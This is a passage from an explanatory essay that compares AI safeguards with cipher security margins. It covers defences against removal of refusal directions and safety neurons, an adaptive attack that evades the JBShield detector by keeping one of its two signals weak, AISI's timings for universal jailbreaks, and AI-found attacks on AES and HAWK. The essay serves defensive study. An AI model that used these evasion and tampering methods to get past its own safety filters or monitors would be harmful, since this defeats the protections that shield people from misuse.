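3. Switch off more of them as training continues, until none of the original safety neurons is active.
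4. Switch them all back on.

The finished model has its original safety neurons plus whatever the rest of the network learned without them. The first two columns of results below give a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, averaged over 313 harmful requests. The last column gives the average success rate of ten kinds of prompt attack. Each cell shows values before and after training.

| Model | Safety neurons removed | Refusal direction removed | Prompt attacks |
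|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The attacker in the first column searched for safety neurons again in the trained model, so these results don't depend on an outdated list. A different search method was more successful against some models, scoring 0.44 on Qwen 3 4B and 0.37 on Llama 3.2 3B. The last column is encouraging because the training used no examples of prompt attacks.

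Some of the benefit comes from additional safety training. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained Gemma 2 2B in the same way but without switching off any neurons during training, the score under neuron removal fell from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and the gradual method gave 0.23. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters.

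On Llama 3 8B they also compared their method with DeepRefusal and circuit breakers. DeepRefusal did nearly as well when the attacker removed the refusal direction, scoring 0.07, and 22% of prompt attacks succeeded against it. Circuit breakers did slightly better against prompt attacks, 16% of which succeeded, but scored 0.79 under one form of neuron removal, almost as bad as having no defence.

The measured side effects were small. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by −3.2 to +0.7 percentage points, and the models refused 1% to 4% of harmless prompts. But those prompts came from the same collection as 150 of the training examples, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless prompts more often.

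*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) addresses the risk that training just moves refusal from one small set of neurons to another. Its method switches off the dominant refusal neurons during training and randomly disables others so that refusal doesn't concentrate in a new small group. Some other defences strengthen the existing safety neurons, which an attacker with the weights can still find.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't directly measure how widely their method spreads refusal. They inferred it from the failure of attacks that depend on refusal being concentrated, so the evidence is only as strong as those attacks. When they let the attacker remove neurons for 15 rounds instead of five, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.13 to 0.29 for Qwen 3 4B. Both scores are still far below the undefended ones, but more than double those after five rounds.

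### What an adaptive attacker changes

A defence can also read the model's activations without changing how the model refuses. JBShield, which Derya and Sunar re-evaluated, looks for one signal of harmful content and another of an attempt to get around a refusal, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers had reported that one kind of automated attack never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B.

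Derya and Sunar designed an attack that keeps one of the two signals weak, since the detector needs both. Across five configurations, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's response, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't solve the problem.

They then built a replacement that measures how well a prompt's activations line up with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It flags combinations that are unusual for both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. An attacker now has to suppress refusal while keeping all 15 numbers looking normal. Their best attack, designed with full knowledge of the new detector, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

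This is an improvement, but Derya and Sunar designed both the detector and the attacks on it, and someone else might find a better attack. A factor of 13 is also small by cryptographic standards, since it adds less than four bits to the work factor.

Using more dimensions doesn't make a detector secure either. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues that got past detectors reading thousands of activations at once. They also cite Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation of circuit breakers and then succeeded every time against both released models. Circuit breakers had excellent results in several columns of the DeepRefusal comparison.

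The low attack success rates against DeepRefusal and the safety-neuron method need the same caution. Both methods were tested with attacks that recomputed the refusal direction or searched for safety neurons again after training, which is better than reusing an old attack unchanged. But the ten kinds of prompt attack in the safety-neuron study were ready-made and not adapted to the trained models.

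### Redundancy rather than diffusion

Spreading refusal over more directions or neurons is meant to have the opposite effect to diffusion in a cipher. Altering one byte early in an AES encryption changes the whole output, whereas the developer of a hardened model wants it to refuse exactly as before if someone removes one refusal direction.

Spreading refusal across several internal signals adds redundancy, as in an error-correcting code. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when four signals add up to more than 8. If the signals are 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing the largest leaves 3, and the model complies. If they are all 5, removing any two leaves 10, and the model still refuses. A cipher-like design would instead take something like the XOR of four yes-or-no signals, so that changing any one would reverse the decision. For a safeguard, this would be worse than one dominant signal, because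 every signal would be a point of failure.

An extra refusal direction also gives an attacker only one more thing to remove, whereas extra rounds in a cipher multiply the attacker's work. Winninger's method finds several refusal directions in seconds on a laptop. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model on harmful answers, an attack that Xie and colleagues exclude from their tests, as do Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. For models with public weights, redundant refusal probably weakens the quickest kinds of tampering without preventing determined tampering.

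Spreading refusal out may help more against people who can only write prompts, since they can't remove the signals one at a time. But the extra signals help only if they don't all fail together. Ifebi and colleagues found prompts that barely activated refusal even though the model had registered the harm, and others for which the harm signal itself was weak. If every refusal signal depends on the same earlier judgement of harm, a prompt that makes the model misjudge harm will suppress all of them, however high the stable rank. Protection against such prompts would require signals that detect harm in different ways.

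## The record of ciphers and deployed safeguards under attack

Developers have no theorem for determining whether all of a model's refusal signals will fail together, so their confidence in a safeguard has to come mostly from attempts to defeat it. Confidence in ciphers also depends on such attempts. The limit of 2^−150 on the probability of four-round AES trails covers one family of attacks, and cryptographers trust AES against the others because public attacks have failed for a quarter of a century.

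### Open competitions and reduced rounds

A cipher designer publishes everything except the key, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, and other people try to break the design. NIST chose AES through an open competition and has run others since, including one that began in 2022 for digital signature schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers. During its second round, Liu (2025) wrote to a public mailing list on NIST's behalf to encourage more attacks on the candidates (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

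Most attacks on a good cipher fail, and a failure doesn't show how close the attacker came. Cryptanalysts therefore also attack versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the number of rounds in the full cipher minus the largest number that anyone can break. An attack counts as a break if it does clearly better than trying every key, even if it is impractical to run.

AES-128 has ten rounds, and the best attacks reach seven, so its margin is three rounds. Attacks become much harder as the number of rounds increases. An attacker needs about 2^21.5 chosen messages to recover part of the key from five rounds, but 2^105 for the seven-round attack that researchers improved in July 2026.

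### Seven rounds of AES

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new attacks on seven-round AES-128 and on HAWK, one of the signature candidates. Its model Claude Mythos Preview found both attacks (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

The AES attack improves on one from 2013. Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker computes forward from the message and backward from its encryption, then looks for a match in a huge table prepared in advance. To reach the middle, the attacker must guess some bytes of the key. For one of those bytes, the 2013 attack tried all 256 values and searched the table each time.

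The new attack avoids this guess by exploiting the structure of the S-box. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a programmer's walkthrough, explains that the S-box first replaces each byte with its reciprocal in a number system of 256 elements, and then applies an affine map. At this stage the attacker has two versions of one collection of bytes, and an unknown byte s separates them. If v is the reciprocal of a byte in the first version, its counterpart in the second is

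s²v ⊕ s.

The attacker can ignore s by comparing a quantity that this formula leaves unchanged. For three values, one such quantity is the ratio (v1 ⊕ v2)/(v1 ⊕ v3). The added s cancels within each bracket, and s² cancels in the division. The attack uses a fingerprint of the whole collection, which takes more computation, so the reduction in work isn't exactly 256-fold. Anthropic estimates that the total speed-up, including other optimisations, is 200 to 800 times.

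Taking reciprocals also gives the AES S-box its good nonlinearity and differential uniformity. An S-box can therefore score very well on both measures and still have an algebraic regularity that helps an attacker.

The improvement doesn't threaten anyone's data. It lowers the estimated work from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, but the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen blocks encrypted under one key. At a terabyte per second, just transmitting those blocks would take about 20 trillion years. Nobody can run the attack in full, so the researchers, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, tested its parts. They recovered 50 of 50 planted keys from seven-round AES, after giving the program the right table entry and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. (Carlini also co-wrote the 2020 paper on recovering a network's weights.)

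Early runs ended with the model reporting that AES was too well studied to yield anything. After a few prompts telling it to look for harder results, the main idea appeared within three days, and the project cost about $100,000 in computing. Checking the result took the two researchers nearly a month. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes the result as a modest step and says the speed-up might not hold up once every detail is worked out.

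Anthropic also described preliminary attacks on LEA, a standard cipher for low-power devices, and Serpent, a finalist in the AES competition.

| Cipher | Full rounds | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 2^105 messages, 2^99 work | 2^105 messages, about 2^90 work |
| LEA | 24 | 13 | 2^98 message pairs, 2^86 work | under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop |
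| Serpent-128 | 32 | 6 | over 2^70 message pairs, 2^90 work | practical to run |

The LEA result best illustrates the purpose of a security margin. A previously impractical attack now finishes within an hour, but the full cipher has 11 more rounds than the attack covers. The designers couldn't have predicted this particular attack, but they had included extra rounds in case one like it was found.

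### HAWK

HAWK had a shorter record. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine schemes that advanced in May. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK ten weeks later.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack on the scheme possible, but had left open whether such a symmetry could be found. Mythos, working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, found one in about 60 hours of work for about $100,000. The expected computation needed to recover a key from HAWK-256, a small version set as a challenge, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

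The attack on HAWK was easy to check because people could run it. Qtonic Quantum's *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (2026), a company newsletter, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result about five hours after Anthropic announced it on NIST's mailing list. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement, although they had known of the attack since June.

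Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) calls HAWK "broken", which is true only by cryptographers' strict standard. The attack roughly halves the effective key length, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no product had to change.

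The case shows that surviving two years of review can be weak evidence of security. NIST had said in May that HAWK's security assumptions were relatively novel and needed better understanding, according to a message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) refuted a separate claim in the scheme's specification. The cryptographer's blog post points out that the Mythos attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Reviewers had apparently not put in enough work to find it.

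AI makes cryptanalysis easier. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models tested on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, concludes that cryptographers must keep reassessing the confidence built up by past cryptanalysis. AES is probably safer than newer public-key schemes, because block ciphers are deliberately messy and don't need the neat mathematical structure that makes public-key cryptography possible.

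### How long safeguards last

The most useful public figures on AI safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation. In 2024 it tried basic attacks on four models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the models complied with 90% to 100% of harmful requests when the testers repeated an attack five times.

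AISI now measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests to one model. An attack counts only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's experts had found one in every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The table also includes results from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's attack team (Davies, 2025), and from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The last row may reflect a looser definition of success.

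| Safeguard | Expert time to defeat it |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading system released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| Newest ChatGPT in May 2026, hacking advice | about 6 hours |

The first two rows show roughly a 40-fold improvement. Some of it came from fixing a known vulnerability, because the attack that took ten minutes was already public, while breaking the later system required a new one. Cryptographers would express a factor of 40 as a little over five bits.

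The middle rows roughly indicate how much classifier-based filters add. AISI credits much of the progress on biological misuse to extra layers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time, and notes that such monitors may cover only one category of request. A 30-fold difference within a single model is consistent with that explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of the filters, because developers also train models harder on biology, and a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block.

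Published defences have done worse in laboratory tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported adaptive attacks on 12 defences that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 were first reported to have attack success rates near zero. TraintoDefend, the defence against weight extraction, failed in much the same way.

Developers can also learn about weaknesses through bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. A claimed prize suggests an upper limit on the cost of breaking a safeguard, since someone who claims $20,000 probably spent less than that on the attack. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, because skilled attackers may not have tried, or may have sold their attack elsewhere for more. Counts of successful attacks are also hard to interpret. In a public contest that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, people found 62,000 vulnerabilities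 in AI agents, but that total depends partly on how many people took part and how often they tried.

Expert hours may also become an outdated measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the relevant measure is computing time, which an attacker can buy in any amount.

### Thirteen bits

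Suppose one rephrasing in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, and each attempt is independent. The attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, and has an even chance of succeeding within about 6,900. Since 10,000 is about 2^13.3, the work factor is about 13 bits. Trying the 2^128 keys of AES-128 in turn takes 2^127 attempts on average.

Better filters would not close this gap. Cutting the attack success rate to one in a million would add fewer than seven bits of security. A safeguard that failed once in a trillion attempts would offer 40 bits, about as much as HAWK-256 had left after the attack that ended its candidacy.

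The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, mostly in ways that help the attacker. Unlike a wrong guess at an AES key, a failed prompt can show how close it came. A chatbot may refuse firmly, hesitate or give part of an answer, and the attacker can base the next attempt on whichever wording did best.

The success rate will also vary between requests. If rephrasing works once in 100 attempts for 1% of harmful requests and never for the rest, the average is still one in 10,000. But an attacker with one of the vulnerable requests needs only about 100 attempts, or fewer than seven bits. A developer who measured only the average would overestimate the protection against those requests and underestimate it for the rest.

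These figures also differ in whether they measure finding an attack or using it. The figure of 2^128 is the number of operations an attacker who already knows the best method needs for each new key. AISI's seven hours are the time it took to find the method. Once a universal jailbreak exists, anyone who has it can use it on the next request with almost no effort, until the developer notices and fixes the problem. HAWK-256 falls between the two, since Anthropic spent $100,000 on finding the attack and recovering each key still takes 2^38 operations.

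### What a hosted service can do

A bank card's four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13 bits. It protects the card fairly well because the machine stops accepting guesses after three mistakes, which gives a thief a 0.03% chance of guessing the PIN.

A cipher can't limit guesses in this way. Someone who has recorded encrypted traffic can test keys on their own computers for as long as they like, without the owner knowing. The cipher's mathematics has to provide all the protection, so designers want keys of 128 bits instead of 13.

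The developer of a hosted chatbot can restrict and monitor attempts, as a bank does. If one in 10,000 prompts succeeds and the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious prompts, each account gives an attacker a 0.2% chance of success, so the attacker expects to use up about 500 accounts. Rate limits slow the attempts down, and identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Monitoring may also reveal a successful attack, which the developer can then block for everyone else.

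These measures depend on the service noticing failed attempts, so they do little against an attacker who practises on another model and sends only the prompts that worked there. A strict limit also catches honest users, which rarely happens at a bank because most customers know their PIN. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, someone who sends 2,000 of them will be flagged 20 times on average.

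None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights. An attacker can then switch off the filters and make unlimited attempts in private, as a codebreaker can with recorded traffic, but the model's safeguard has at most 13 bits of security. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Looking for a reduced-round safeguard

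Attacks on reduced-round versions of a cipher give its users early warning. Researchers might break seven rounds of a ten-round cipher, then eight some years later, and users would have time to move to another cipher before anyone broke all ten. Developers of AI safeguards would benefit from weakened versions whose failure gave similar warning.

AISI found that scores on a general capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Testing an attack on a smaller or less capable model would therefore reveal little about whether it works on a larger or more capable one.

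Removing one layer of protection at a time is closer to removing rounds from a cipher. A tester might find that 10% of attacks get past a model's trained refusals and 1% get past its filter. If the two layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past both. If every prompt that gets past the filter also gets past the refusals, the figure is 1%. AES has a theorem about how its rounds combine, but a developer has to test the complete system to learn how its layers combine.

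AISI defeats the complete systems it tests. A cipher's security margin consists of the rounds that attackers haven't reached, so by that definition the safeguards AISI has tested have no margin, and a cipher with the same record would not get through a competition.

A safeguard could still have a margin against a particular attacker. If a developer wants to stop anyone who will spend less than ten hours on an attack, and experts with full knowledge of the design need 40, the margin is fourfold. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It also argues that safeguards on the most capable models can be worthwhile even if they only delay misuse, because the delay gives society time to prepare. A cipher can't rely on that argument, because an encrypted medical record may have to stay secret for decades.

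Some of the safety margin currently comes from models' limited abilities. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Misalignment is a different danger from users defeating a filter, but the same reasoning about margins applies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

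A margin of that kind shrinks every time a model improves, perhaps without warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AES still has ten rounds, so only a better attack can reduce its margin.

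The October review was also less independent than an attack on a NIST candidate. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, which the HAWK team didn't have over attacks on HAWK. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

A developer with too little margin can also hold back a model until its safeguards improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models. The pause is to last until the company's misuse filters improve, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at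 least six weeks, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Like HAWK's withdrawal, the release pause kept a design out of general use because its protection was too weak. But anyone could run the attack on HAWK and see why the team withdrew it. To judge whether Anthropic's filters have improved enough to end the pause, outsiders would need comparable evidence, such as how many hours independent experts took to defeat the old and new filters.
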